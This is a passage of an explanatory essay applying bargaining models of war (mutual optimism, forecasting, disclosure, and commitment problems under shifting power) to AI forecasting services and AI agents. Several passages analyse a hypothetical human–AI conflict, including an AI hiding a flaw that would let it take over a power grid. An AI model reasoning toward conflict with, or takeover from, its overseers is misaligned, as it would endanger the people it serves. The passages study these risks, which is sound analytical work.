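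(1 − q) × 0.9 + q × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.9 − 0.6q.

This is more than 0.5 whenever q is below two thirds. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when q is below this threshold, and B optimistic when B is strong. War then breaks out exactly when both are optimistic. As in Fearon's version with hidden costs, A knowingly risks war for the chance of better terms.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this sort of model. They argued that once B refuses, A knows that B is strong and would rather call B on a hotline and settle for 0.5 than fight for 0.3, so war occurs only because the model doesn't let A call. Slantchev and Tarar answer that B might have more than two possible levels of strength. A refusal then rules out only the weakest, and A can rationally hold out again. In one of their examples, B's probability of winning might be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and after B refuses the lowest offer, A is still too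 optimistic to offer what the strongest B would accept.

They also point out that if one side could always prevent a war by making another call, it could repeat its old terms forever and never have to concede anything. Bargaining over territory or power works partly because the dissatisfied side can stop talking and attack.

### What the later replies settled

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that B knows the true odds in Slantchev and Tarar's main example, so only A can be optimistic. They also object to using two thirds as the threshold for optimism. A starts to risk war at that point, so it is true by definition that an optimistic A risks war.

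They prefer to say that mutual optimism exists in bargaining when the two sides' expected returns from fighting add up to more than the whole prize. This restates the rule from the start of the section, where A's 0.7 and B's 0.5 added up to 1.2. The next table applies it to the example with a strong or weak B.

| Chance that B is strong | A's estimate of its chance of winning | What A takes | Could A and a strong B both gain from a deal? | Chance of war |
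|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.5 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.9 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.9 | No | 0.05 |

War is most likely in the second row, where the two estimates are close enough for a deal. A passes up that deal because it hopes to get much more from a weak B. War then becomes less likely as A grows more confident. *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2016) counts this pattern as evidence against blaming optimism for war. It tries four definitions of mutual optimism and finds none that is both necessary and sufficient for war once each side has some private information about its strength.

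The pattern depends on A's belief being calibrated, as the last column assumes. If A sees a 5 per cent chance of facing a strong B but the true figure is 60 per cent, A still takes 0.9 and war follows six times in ten. Correcting the estimate to 60 per cent would not make war less likely, because A takes 0.9 unless its estimate is above two thirds.

The two camps differ in their assumption about who can stop a war. In Fey and Ramsay's theorem, either side can have peace by declining to fight, whereas in Slantchev and Tarar's model a dissatisfied side can reject the terms and attack. Fey and Ramsay later called their original assumption a thought experiment and studied games in which either side can start a war. They found that optimism on one side is then enough to create some risk of war. They compare war to the light in an office shared by two students. Either student can turn it on, so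 finding both there with the light on doesn't show that it took both of them to turn it on.

By that point, both camps accept that uncertainty about who would win can lead rational sides to war. They still disagree about whether to call the cause mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption fits most wars better, since a country under attack can't get peace by declining to fight. The theorem is still useful when each side sees how confident the other is and can still accept the earlier terms. Someone judging a particular dispute should therefore ask whether the terms would still be available after a refusal, and whether there would be time to accept them.

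Even an agent with time to think may find an opponent's eagerness hard to interpret. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) argues that a state may attack because it cares intensely about the dispute, even if it expects to lose. In the dice game, if some Bobs enjoy playing whatever they roll, Alice can reasonably play with a 6 against a Bob who agrees to play. A careful Bob with a 6 may think the same about Alice, so the two can end up playing each other. Debs applies this to 1914, when both France and Germany celebrated Russia's general mobilisation. Russian officials arguably lacked confidence in victory but still preferred war, so the Germans could infer little about Russia's strength from that choice.

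### When only one side learns the truth

Fey and Ramsay's *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) bears directly on private forecasts. It shows that if two mutually optimistic sides are at peace, giving one of them full information leads to war.

Their example involves a new weapon such as poison gas. Each side secretly has gas, gas masks or neither, with equal probability. Peace gives each side half the prize, and either can attack. A side with gas beats an unprotected side 90 per cent of the time, but a side with masks beats a side with gas 70 per cent of the time. All other fights are even. Suppose a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

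If both sides have masks, each has an average chance of winning of about 0.57 against an unknown opponent. A fight seems to be worth 0.52, more than half of the prize, so both are optimistic. Yet neither attacks, because each knows that an opponent with gas would attack. An opponent that holds back therefore has no gas, so the masks give no advantage and the fight would be even, worth only 0.45.

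Now suppose A gets a perfect forecast of any fight, and B knows this but doesn't see the forecast. An A with gas would no longer attack a B with masks, because it would know it would probably lose. So when A holds back, B can no longer conclude that A has no gas. B's chance goes back up to 0.57, and B starts the war.

Counting the nine equally likely combinations of weapons shows the effect on the overall risk.

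| Who has a perfect forecast of the fight | Combinations that lead to war |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 of 9 |
| Only A | 7 of 9 |
| Both sides | 4 of 9 |

Four combinations still lead to war when both sides know everything, because the peaceful division is fixed at half each. If the sides could change the division, a shared forecast could prevent those wars too. If A had a 90 per cent chance of winning, for example, it would accept any share above 0.85, and B would concede up to 0.95. But if only A has the forecast, B has to decide whether to believe what A says about it.

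In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, war is likely even though neither side is optimistic about winning. Each side may have a hidden weakness. A side that expects any opponent without the weakness to attack will take restraint as a sign of weakness and attack first. The example also has a peaceful outcome, in which neither side expects an attack, so whether war occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

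### Why good forecasters still face secrets

A forecaster needs accurate information about both sides' forces, but B has as much reason to bluff about its strength as about its readiness to fight. In the example where B is either strong or weak, a weak B that passed for strong would keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.1.

States that start with no private information about their strength may still choose to create uncertainty by arming unpredictably and hiding their military programmes, as Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008).

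A version of the running example shows why. Suppose that B starts out weak and can secretly become strong by spending 0.1. If A expects B to arm, A leaves it 0.5, and B does better not to arm, because it gets the 0.5 anyway. If A expects B not to arm, A leaves it only 0.1, and B does better to arm and fight, which is worth 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4. Whichever choice A predicts, B does better to make the other one. In the stable outcome, B arms two times in three, A leaves B only 0.1 one time in four, and they fight one time in six.

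Even if A predicts B's strategy perfectly, A learns only that B arms two times in three. To avoid a war, A has to find out whether B has armed this time. Better spying would help with that, unlike better reasoning about B's incentives.

AI forecasting services for governments would have the same problem. Suppose a company sells two rival governments the same forecast, based on satellite images, published budgets and the record of past wars. This should reduce disagreement that comes from reading public evidence differently. But each government would also want to add what it knows about its own forces and keep the result to itself.

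Suppose the public forecast gives A an even chance of winning. A has a secret weapon that raises its chance to 0.8 in its own forecast, while B has a secret defence that lowers A's chance to 0.3 in B's forecast. A's true chance, given both secrets, might be 0.6. Both services have made good use of the information they have, but their estimates differ by 0.5, far more than the 0.2 they would lose by fighting. If each government knows that the other also has secrets, both should move their estimates towards the public one, though they can only guess how far.

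Better forecasting services would also give governments more reason to mislead them. Even if a rival can count its tanks from orbit, a state can still hide a secret alliance or a flaw in its software, and it can stage troop movements to make the rival's forecasts wrong. Two great powers with similar services might therefore remain about as uncertain about each other as before.

A great power facing a much weaker state would probably gain more, because the weaker state is less able to hide things or buy good forecasts of its own. The stronger state would be less likely to demand more than the weaker one will concede. But if the weaker state overrates its own chances, the stronger state's private forecast won't correct that. The stronger state would have to lower its demands or convince the weaker one, which has good reason to distrust a forecast from a service its rival controls. A forecast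 published by a neutral body would be more useful for peace, even if it were slightly less accurate.

### Proving strength without giving it away

It would be easier to reward a side for telling the truth if it could prove what it said. Suppose that B's chance of winning is 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, with each equally likely, and that B can let inspectors verify which it is. If B says nothing, A at first assumes the average, 0.4. B can therefore get better terms by inviting inspectors if its chance is 0.6. Once A expects this, it assumes that a silent B has an average chance of only 0.3, so B also invites inspectors if its chance is 0.4. A then infers from silence that B's chance is 0.2. This process, which economists call unraveling, can reveal every side's strength even when disclosure is voluntary.

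Unraveling can stop early. If inspections are expensive, a side with only a little to gain will stay silent. If A isn't sure B can prove its strength, A can't tell whether B's silence is a sign of weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts Slantchev and Tarar's model to show that proof can also be dangerous in itself. In this version, B has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack unless it knows where the weak point is. Inspectors who assess B's army would also find the weak point.

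In the running example, a strong B gets 0.5 by fighting an A that takes too much. If B proves its strength through an inspection, A leaves it exactly 0.5, but the inspection also reveals B's weak point, which A can then attack. B therefore does better to refuse the inspection and fight, even though the war was avoidable. If B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, unraveling would work again, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that it may be hard to limit what an inspection reveals.

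DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure instead. B reveals its strength and its weak point only if A has already committed to a particular deal and to not exploiting the weak point. In the example, A might commit to taking 0.4 of the prize if B turns out to be strong. Each side would then be 0.1 better off than if they fought.

They prove that agents with this ability always have an efficient outcome available, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse. Each agent chooses a device that controls what the agent reveals and does. If the other agents' devices match the agreement, the device reveals its agent's private information and carries out the deal. If another agent has chosen a different device, it withholds the information from that agent and punishes it. An agent therefore can't gain by learning the others' secrets and then breaking the deal. The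 agents can agree on any outcome they could bring about together, as long as each gets at least what it could get while the others punished it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe computer programs that could do this by reading and simulating each other. Two programs that each waited for the other to cooperate would never finish, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. A shared random signal makes them do so at the same time. If the probability is 1 per cent, a cheat can exploit this to gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

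Such programs would be hard for AI agents to use. An agent must prove that the code it shows is the code that controls its behaviour, without revealing any secrets in that code. One suggestion is to put copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other and report back only what the agreement allows. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Modern AI systems also have no short list of commitments to read. Any commitments may be spread across a neural network's many internal numbers, and separately trained agents might not be able to interpret each other's numbers unless their developers had planned for it. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough at the time of writing, and they present their result as an ideal to aim for.

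More capable AI systems might still fail to reach it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that they could become able to start a destructive conflict before they learn to inspect each other. An agent might also hesitate to spend months building a more transparent successor while its rivals get stronger. If a system is very complex, the only way to find out how willing it is to fight might be to run simulations that take a lot of computation. Partial progress isn't necessarily safer, because agents that can make more credible commitments can also make more credible threats, and two agents may commit themselves to incompatible demands.

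*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene. A government that wanted others to believe its AI negotiator would therefore have a reason to give up the power to overrule it. That might secure one agreement, but the government would lose its best protection against the negotiator's mistakes.

The theorem also only guarantees that a good outcome exists. There may be many efficient deals, some better for one side and some for the other, and the agents still have to settle on the same one.

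### Why humans and AI systems might disagree about who would win

Besides the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities, Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree widely about the result of a conflict. People can't easily read a system's abilities or plans from its internal workings. A war between humans and AI systems would also be the first of its kind and involve new weapons, so neither side could learn much from earlier wars. And the two sides might analyse the same information in very different ways.

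If Goldstein is right about that last difference, a government and an AI system would also learn less from each other than the players in Fey and Ramsay's theorem do. Alice learns from Bob's willingness to play because she knows how he would reason about each number. A government that saw an unexpectedly confident AI system might conclude that the system had found something the government had missed, or that it was making a strange error of a kind AI systems make. The AI system could draw either conclusion about the government. If each explains the other's confidence as a mistake, neither has much reason to revise its own estimate.

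An AI system's strength would be especially hard to prove because its main advantage might be a secret that works only once. Suppose the system knows of a flaw that would let it take over a power grid. It could convince humans of its strength by showing them the flaw, but they would then repair it and the system would lose its advantage. A conditional deal would require humans to promise not to repair the flaw, but they would be unlikely to make that promise and could hardly prove that they had kept it.

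Goldstein's proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better. This would be most useful for avoiding a fight if both sides accepted the results. If humans tested a system in secret and concluded that it would lose a conflict, they would hold out for better terms, while the system might be as confident as before. Sharing the results could correct the system's estimate only if the system believed them, and it would have reason not to if it expected humans to exaggerate their strength.

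## Check how much uncertainty the forecast leaves

Even a private forecast can prevent a war if A learns from it exactly what B will concede, because A then asks for no more than that. Real forecasts leave some doubt about p. Fey (2015) showed in *Learning to Fight* that enough information eventually brings peace, but that removing only part of the doubt can make war more likely, contrary to what political scientists have often assumed.

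### Asking for more and risking refusal

In Fey's model, B knows p and A doesn't. A makes one demand, x, which B can only accept or reject, and rejection means war. Both sides know how much a war would harm each of them. At first A has no idea how strong it is, so it treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

In the running example, B gets 1 − x by accepting and 1 − p − 0.1 by fighting, so it fights whenever p is below x − 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B accepts when p is above 0.6, which has a 40 per cent chance. If A demands 0.71 instead, it gets another 0.01 in nearly all of those cases, which is worth about 0.004 on average. But there is a 1 per cent chance that p lies between 0.6 and 0.61, where B would accept a demand for 0.7 but fight over 0.71. A then gets p − 0.1 from a war instead of about p + 0.1 from a deal, a loss of 0.2, or 0.002 on average. This is smaller than the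 average gain, so A does better by demanding 0.71.

A keeps raising its demand until the gain and the loss are equal. Let t be x − cB, the value of p below which B fights. Let F(t) be the probability that p is below t, which is also the risk of war, and let f(t) be the probability density at t, which measures how likely p is to be very close to t. The best demand satisfies

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = 1 / (cA + cB).

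Statisticians call the left side the hazard rate. Here it is the chance that a slightly higher demand will make B fight, divided by the chance that B will accept the demand.

When every value of p is equally likely, F(t) = t and f(t) = 1. The equation becomes 1 / (1 − t) = 5, so t is 0.8. A demands 0.9, and war follows 80 per cent of the time. A runs such a high risk because it loses little if B refuses, compared with what it could get from a weak B.

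### How one piece of news changes the demand

Suppose A now gets one piece of news about its strength before it makes its demand. The news is good with probability p and bad with probability 1 − p, so a stronger A is more likely to hear good news. The news could come from a skirmish, a spy, a war game or someone else's war. For example, European governments sent officers to watch the American Civil War, and the air battles over Lebanon in 1982 gave outsiders some idea of how American and Soviet aircraft compared.

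After bad news, low values of p become more likely and high values less likely. By Bayes' rule, the density changes from 1 to 2(1 − p), which makes F(t) = 1 − (1 − t)². The equation for the best demand is then

2 / (1 − t) = 5,

so t = 0.6. A lowers its demand from 0.9 to 0.7, and the risk of war is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

After good news, the density is 2p and F(t) = t². The equation is

2t / (1 − t²) = 5,

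which gives t ≈ 0.82. A raises its demand to about 0.92, and the risk of war is 0.82², or about 67 per cent.

Either kind of news makes A less uncertain by the usual measure, reducing the variance of its belief about p by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18. But the risk rises in one case and falls in the other, because the news also changes what A expects and what it asks for.

| News | A's demand | Risk of war if A still demanded 0.9 | Risk of war at A's new demand |
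|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 80% | 80% |
| Bad | 0.70 | 96% | 84% |
| Good | 0.92 | 64% | 67% |
| Average of good and bad | | 80% | 76% |

The averages and the third column follow from Fey's formulas, though he doesn't calculate them. Good and bad news are equally likely before A hears either, so each average is halfway between the values for good and bad news.

The risk of war is higher after bad news, at 84 per cent, because A tends to hear bad news when B is strong, and A's lower demand makes up for only part of the difference. Bad news never causes a B to fight when it would otherwise have accepted, because a B that would concede 0.9 will also concede 0.7. The only extra wars in this example come after good news, when p lies between 0.80 and 0.82 and B would have accepted 0.90 but refuses 0.92. Bad news prevents many more wars than that, so the average risk falls. The average is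 a better guide than the 84 per cent for deciding whether A should have the forecast at all.

### When fighting costs almost as much as the prize

Fey proves that bad news makes war more likely than no news does if the two sides' total cost is less than a quarter of the prize. Good news also makes war more likely than no news does if the total cost is more than three quarters of the prize and A's own cost is at least a quarter.

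The second result is more worrying because the forecast causes wars. Suppose a fight would cost A 0.5 and B 0.45. Without news, A demands 0.5, and B fights 5 per cent of the time. After bad news, A cuts its demand to 0.45, which even the strongest B accepts, so there is no war. After good news, solving 2t / (1 − t²) = 1 / 0.95 gives t ≈ 0.43. A demands about 0.88, and the risk of war is 0.43², or about 18 per cent. The average risk across good and bad news is about 9 per cent, nearly double the risk without news.

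If A had kept its demand at 0.5 after the good news, the risk would have been only 0.25 per cent. A gambles on a higher demand because B is now probably weak and might concede a great deal. Having the news raises A's expected return from about 0.45 to 0.56, lowers B's from about 0.50 to 0.35, and nearly doubles the expected damage from fighting. An agent may therefore be willing to buy a forecast that makes war more likely.

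The next table applies Fey's formulas to other costs, with each side bearing half. The averages are again an addition to his results.

| Total cost of fighting | Risk without news | After bad news | After good news | Average with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 96% | 82% | 89% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
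| 0.95 | 5% | 0% | 18% | 9% |

In these calculations, the news lowers the average risk until the total cost reaches about 0.90 and raises it above that. Few disputes have costs that high relative to the prize, so this version of the model mostly supports the view that information helps. But the threshold depends heavily on what A believes at the start. If A has no idea of its strength, it already takes large risks when the cost of war is low, so a forecast can do little to make it bolder.

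The result changes if A starts out cautious. In the earlier example, where B is either strong or weak, A takes 0.9 and risks war if the chance that B is strong is below two thirds. Otherwise A takes 0.5, which is safe. If that chance is 80 per cent, A takes 0.5 and there is no war. Now suppose A buys a report on whether B is strong or weak.

| How often the report is right | Does A take 0.9 after a report that B is weak? | Chance of war |
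|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 0% |
| 70% | Yes | 24% |
| 80% | Yes | 16% |
| 90% | Yes | 8% |
| 100% | Yes | 0% |

A report that is right 60 per cent of the time is too unreliable for A to act on. Once the accuracy passes two thirds, A starts to gamble on reports that B is weak, and war follows whenever B is in fact strong. Further improvements make such errors rarer, so A is most dangerous when its forecast is just good enough to act on. This calculation isn't in Fey's paper, but it applies the logic of his costly case with ordinary costs.

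### Several pieces of news

More information can keep the risk high for some time. Suppose that A hears only bad news. In Fey's model, the hazard rate after k bad signals is (k + 1) / (1 − t), and the risk of war works out as

1 − ((k + 1)(cA + cB))^(k + 1),

as long as (k + 1)(cA + cB) is below 1. With a total cost of 0.2, the risk goes from 80 per cent with no news to 84 per cent after one bad signal, 78 per cent after two and 59 per cent after three. After the fourth, A demands only 0.1 and there is no war. With a total cost of 0.1, the risk is still about 92 per cent after six bad signals in a row, compared with 90 per cent at the start, and A doesn't make a completely safe demand until after the ninth.

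Fey proves that any set of signals containing at least one piece of bad news can leave the risk of war higher than it was with no signals, if the cost of fighting is low enough. For any fixed number of signals k, he also finds costs at which the risk rises with a probability of at least k / (k + 1), so at least 90% with nine signals. In his example with five signals, A has at least a one in six chance of getting news that raises the risk if the total cost is below about 0.12.

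These results are weaker than they sound because they hold at low costs, where A was already very likely to cause a war. At a total cost of 0.1, the risk without news is 90 per cent, so a signal can add at most ten points. In the running example, the average risk falls from 80 per cent with no signals to 76 per cent after one and about 70 per cent after two. Fey proves that, for any given costs, the risk falls to zero as the number of signals grows without limit, because A eventually learns p.

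New information can make A more uncertain for a while. In Fey's example, A would beat a weak B four times in five and a strong B three times in five, and is at first 75 per cent sure that B is weak. Bad news lowers this to 60 per cent, which is closer to an even guess. But if each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, A demands 0.9 both before and after the news. News that doesn't change A's demand can't change the average chance of war, so it stays at 25 per cent.

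Fey also considers battles that change the balance of power as well as reveal it. If losing a battle multiplies A's chance of winning the war by β, bad news raises the risk only when the total cost is below β/4. In the running example, bad news would no longer raise the risk if the defeat cut A's chance of winning by a fifth or more, because A would lower its demand further to reflect its weaker position.

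### Narrowing a belief and shifting it

An earlier result seems to contradict Fey's. *Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) uses a similar model, in which a challenger doesn't know what the defender will concede. Reed argued that states are most uncertain about each other when their power is nearly equal, and that this uncertainty makes conflict more likely. According to Fey, Reed found that the risk of war falls when the variance of a country's belief falls and the mean stays the same.

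In the running example, the risk of war falls as A's uncertainty about p narrows. Suppose A knows that p lies in a range of width W centred on 0.5, with every value in the range equally likely. The risk of war is 1 − 0.2/W when W is more than 0.2, and zero otherwise. A range from 0 to 1 gives a risk of 80 per cent, and a range from 0.25 to 0.75 gives 60 per cent. If A knows that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, it demands 0.5, which every possible B accepts, because demanding more would risk losing 0.2 to gain at most 0.2.

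Reed's result and Fey's are both correct, but they describe different changes in A's belief about p. Reed narrows the belief without moving its mean, which real news rarely does, because good or bad news moves the mean as well. The risk of war also depends on the shape of the new belief. If A learns for certain from a forecast whether p is in the upper or the lower half of its range, the mean moves by 0.25 either way, but the risk of war falls from 80 to 60 per cent in both cases. Fey's signal leaves every value of p possible, so after bad news A can still hope that B is weak, and after good news A can still run into a strong B.

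A forecast that limits the error is therefore safer than one that only shifts the odds. In this example, an error of at most 0.1 in either direction is enough for peace, because the remaining range is no wider than the total cost of fighting. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) finds a similar threshold in a model of civil war, in which a government divides a country's resources before anyone knows how strong the rebels will be. If the uncertainty is below the threshold, the government offers enough to guarantee peace, so reducing the uncertainty further has no effect on the chance of war. Above the threshold, the government risks war, and more uncertainty makes war more likely.

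In Fey's model, a country receives information without having to seek it. In *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), Philip Arena and Scott Wolford let a country choose how much to spend on weapons and how much on intelligence about its opponent. More spending on intelligence makes the signal more accurate. Fey reports that a rational country in their model may choose a level of spying at which some signals make war more likely than it would be without spying. Fey's own result shows that learning can make war more likely even without a trade-off between spies and weapons. However, Lindsey (2016) argues in a doctoral dissertation that states will often fail to gather information about their opponents.

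### What depends on the single offer

Fey's main model ends with one final demand, but real negotiators can usually try again. Fey therefore also considers a version in which A makes an offer, receives news if B refuses, and then makes a second offer. In this version, every B rejects the first offer, and the risk of war is the same as with one offer. A weak B might want to settle before the news exposes its weakness, but A knows that only the weakest opponents would accept early, so A has reason to ask for more.

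In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) give a more general reason to take the simple model seriously. If only one side has private information, many bargaining procedures lead to the same outcome as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a weak B and a strong B would both settle, they must get the same terms, because otherwise the one with the worse terms would copy the other. If B is too strong to accept those terms, it fights, as it would after an ultimatum. The result doesn't cover surprise attacks or other tactics that change what a war would be worth.

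The matching offer could be modest enough for every B to accept, rather than the aggressive one that A would choose for itself. This is consistent with the finding in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2008) that the two sides can reach a peaceful agreement through offers and counteroffers if the dissatisfied side is patient enough. So Fey's percentages apply best when A can set the terms and walk away, and are a poor guide to how often war will happen when B can make its own proposals.

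### What depends on B knowing its own strength

The model also assumes that B knows p exactly. If neither side knew p in the running example, both would expect A to win half the time. A would demand 0.6, and B would accept the remaining 0.4 because it would expect the same from fighting, so there would be no war. If B alone learned p, and A knew this, A would demand 0.9 and the risk of war would rise to 80 per cent.

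*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models two sides, A and B. B doesn't know its own strength at first but can pay to learn it secretly, for instance through military exercises or weapons tests. If learning is very expensive, B doesn't do it, and the two sides stay at peace. If learning is cheap, B always does it, and there is some risk of war. The risk is highest when the cost is moderate and A can't tell whether B has learned.

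When the uncertainty about B's strength is large compared with the costs of war, A may make a harsh demand that only an informed B would ever accept, and B may turn out to be uninformed. In the running example, a demand of 0.9 would leave B with 0.1. An informed B accepts that one time in five, when it knows it is weak, but an uninformed B expects 0.4 from fighting and always refuses. Once A has made the demand, a better forecast for an uninformed B would make war less likely, because B might discover that it was too weak to fight.

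## Check whether the forecast shows one side losing power

In the examples so far, one bargain or one fight ended the dispute, but real disputes often go on for years, and the balance of power can change in the meantime. If both sides correctly foresee that A will soon be much weaker, A may launch a preventive attack while it still has the advantage, even if the two sides agree on every prediction.

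### A correct forecast that causes a war

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. B makes an offer in each period, and A accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight in the first period gets the prize in both periods, for a total of 2. Both sides know that A's chance of winning a fight is 0.8 in the first period but will fall to 0.3 in the second, and that a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

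If A attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole first prize, which is 1. In the second period, A could expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a fight, so B will offer it only 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, which is less than 1.5, so A attacks.

If A failed to foresee its decline, it would accept a deal. It would expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the second period, so it would value peace at up to 1.7. B could satisfy A by offering 0.8 now, because 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. A would discover its mistake only in the second period, when B offered it 0.2.

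| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foresees its decline and attacks | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| A doesn't foresee its decline and makes a deal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With foresight, A gains 0.5 and B loses 0.7, a net loss of 0.2. The war is still wasteful, because both sides would prefer any division that gave A between 1.5 and 1.7 of the total. For example, B could promise A 1 now and 0.6 later. But when the 0.6 came due, A could get only 0.2 by fighting, so B would gain by breaking the promise, and A knows this in advance.

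Let p₁ be A's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance in the second period. A attacks if

2p₁ − cA > 1 + p₂ − cA, or 2p₁ − p₂ > 1.

In the example, 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, which is more than 1, so A attacks. A would keep the peace if its later chance of winning were at least 0.6. The cost of fighting cancels out because it reduces what A can get by attacking now and what it can demand later by the same amount. But if cA is larger than p₂, A can't credibly threaten to fight in the second period, so B offers it nothing then, and A attacks in the first period only if 2p₁ − cA > 1. With p₁ at 0.8, a cost of 0.6 or more would deter A.

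Better foresight of future power can also prevent a war. If A's later chance will be 0.7 but A fears it will be 0.3, A attacks even though peace could have been worth 1.6. More often, neither side knows whether the decline will happen. When A's chance will either fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.8, A attacks if it thinks a fall is more than 40 per cent likely.

| Chance that A declines | Risk of war if neither side knows more | Risk of war if both can foresee whether A will decline |
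|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% |

So a perfect forecast makes war more likely if A was not worried enough to attack without it, and less likely if A was.

### Powell's account of war

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that political scientists had focused too much on private information, which he thought explained long wars poorly. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) report in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* that civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average. They also report Powell's view that private information can't explain how the Second World War began.

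Powell found the same mechanism in three kinds of conflict: preventive wars, attacks by a side that would gain from striking first (covered in a later section), and disputes over something that itself brings power, like the islands that Stalin wanted from Finland. In each, a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war because the side that gains power can't promise not to use it.

The running example shows why no agreement works. A will accept no less than 1.5 of the total of 2, which leaves B at most 0.5 over both periods. But by fighting in the second period, B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in that period alone. B will therefore later want to break any agreement that A would accept, whoever makes the offers.

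The usual reading of Powell's condition is that bigger shifts in power are more dangerous. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, adds that a shift of a given size is more dangerous if the rising side starts out weaker. The stronger side already expects to win nearly everything, so a weak opponent has little more to offer it. In the two-period example, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than B's present chance of winning. If A's chance will fall from 0.9 to 0.6, A attacks, because the fall of 0.3 is larger than B's present chance of 0.1. If A's chance will fall from 0.6 to 0.3, A accepts a deal, because the same fall is smaller than B's present chance of 0.4.

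*The Armed Peace*, by Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), objects that this mechanism doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-period example simply assumes that the winner keeps both prizes. Suppose instead that a fight settles the second prize only with probability s, and that otherwise B recovers and leaves A with 0.2. Attacking is then worth

0.8 − 0.1 + 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.9 + 0.6s.

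This is more than 1.2 only if s is above one half. So even if A correctly forecasts its own decline, it will attack only if it also expects that a victory would probably last.

### Why a sudden shift is more dangerous

Suppose the dispute runs for four periods, with a prize of 1 in each, and a fight decides who gets the prize in every remaining period. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now and will be 0.3 by the end. If the whole drop comes right after the first period, A can expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.3 by attacking now. If A waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period and can then demand only 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the other three. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8, so A attacks.

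If A's chance falls by 0.1 each period instead, B can prevent a war.

| Period | A's chance of winning | What A could expect by attacking then | What B gives A in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These payments add up to 2.3, exactly what A could get by fighting at the start. A can wait because it will still be strong enough next period to insist on the next payment. After a sudden fall, A could no longer insist on anything, so B would have to compensate A for the whole decline at once, which B can't do. In a 1996 paper that Goldstein cites, Fearon similarly argued that rational sides may be able to keep bargaining if power shifts continuously.

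A gradual shift can still cause a war. If A's chance fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in the same three steps, attacking at once would be worth 3.1 to A, while waiting would be worth at most 3.0.

The speed of a rival's rise also affects how leaders judge it. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Goldstein quotes, argues that leaders take a fast rise as a sign that the rival will overtake them and end up far ahead. A fast rise also gives them less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement. Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 fits this pattern, because a nuclear weapon would have shifted the balance of power abruptly.

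### What the rising side can do

B gets only 0.3 from the war, so if it foresees the danger it has good reason to look for a way out.

B could slow its own rise. If B held A's later chance at 0.6, it could keep the peace by giving A all of the first prize and half of the second. That would leave B with 0.5, which is better than 0.3. This works only if A can see that B is holding back and B can't speed up again once A has lost its advantage. A country's strength also comes partly from its population and industry, which its government may be unable or unwilling to restrain. If a third rival keeps growing, B may be afraid to slow down.

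B could also borrow to pay A more now. In the example, B has only 1 to give in the first period. If it borrowed 0.3 against the second prize, it could give A 1.3 now and 0.2 later, which adds up to the 1.5 that A needs. McBride and Skaperdas point out that war in models of this kind depends on a limit to what one side can pay the other in a single period, and that borrowing could remove the limit. But B may refuse to repay once it is strong, so a lender has the same worry as A. Borrowing also doesn't help if A wants something that money can't buy, such as a secure border.

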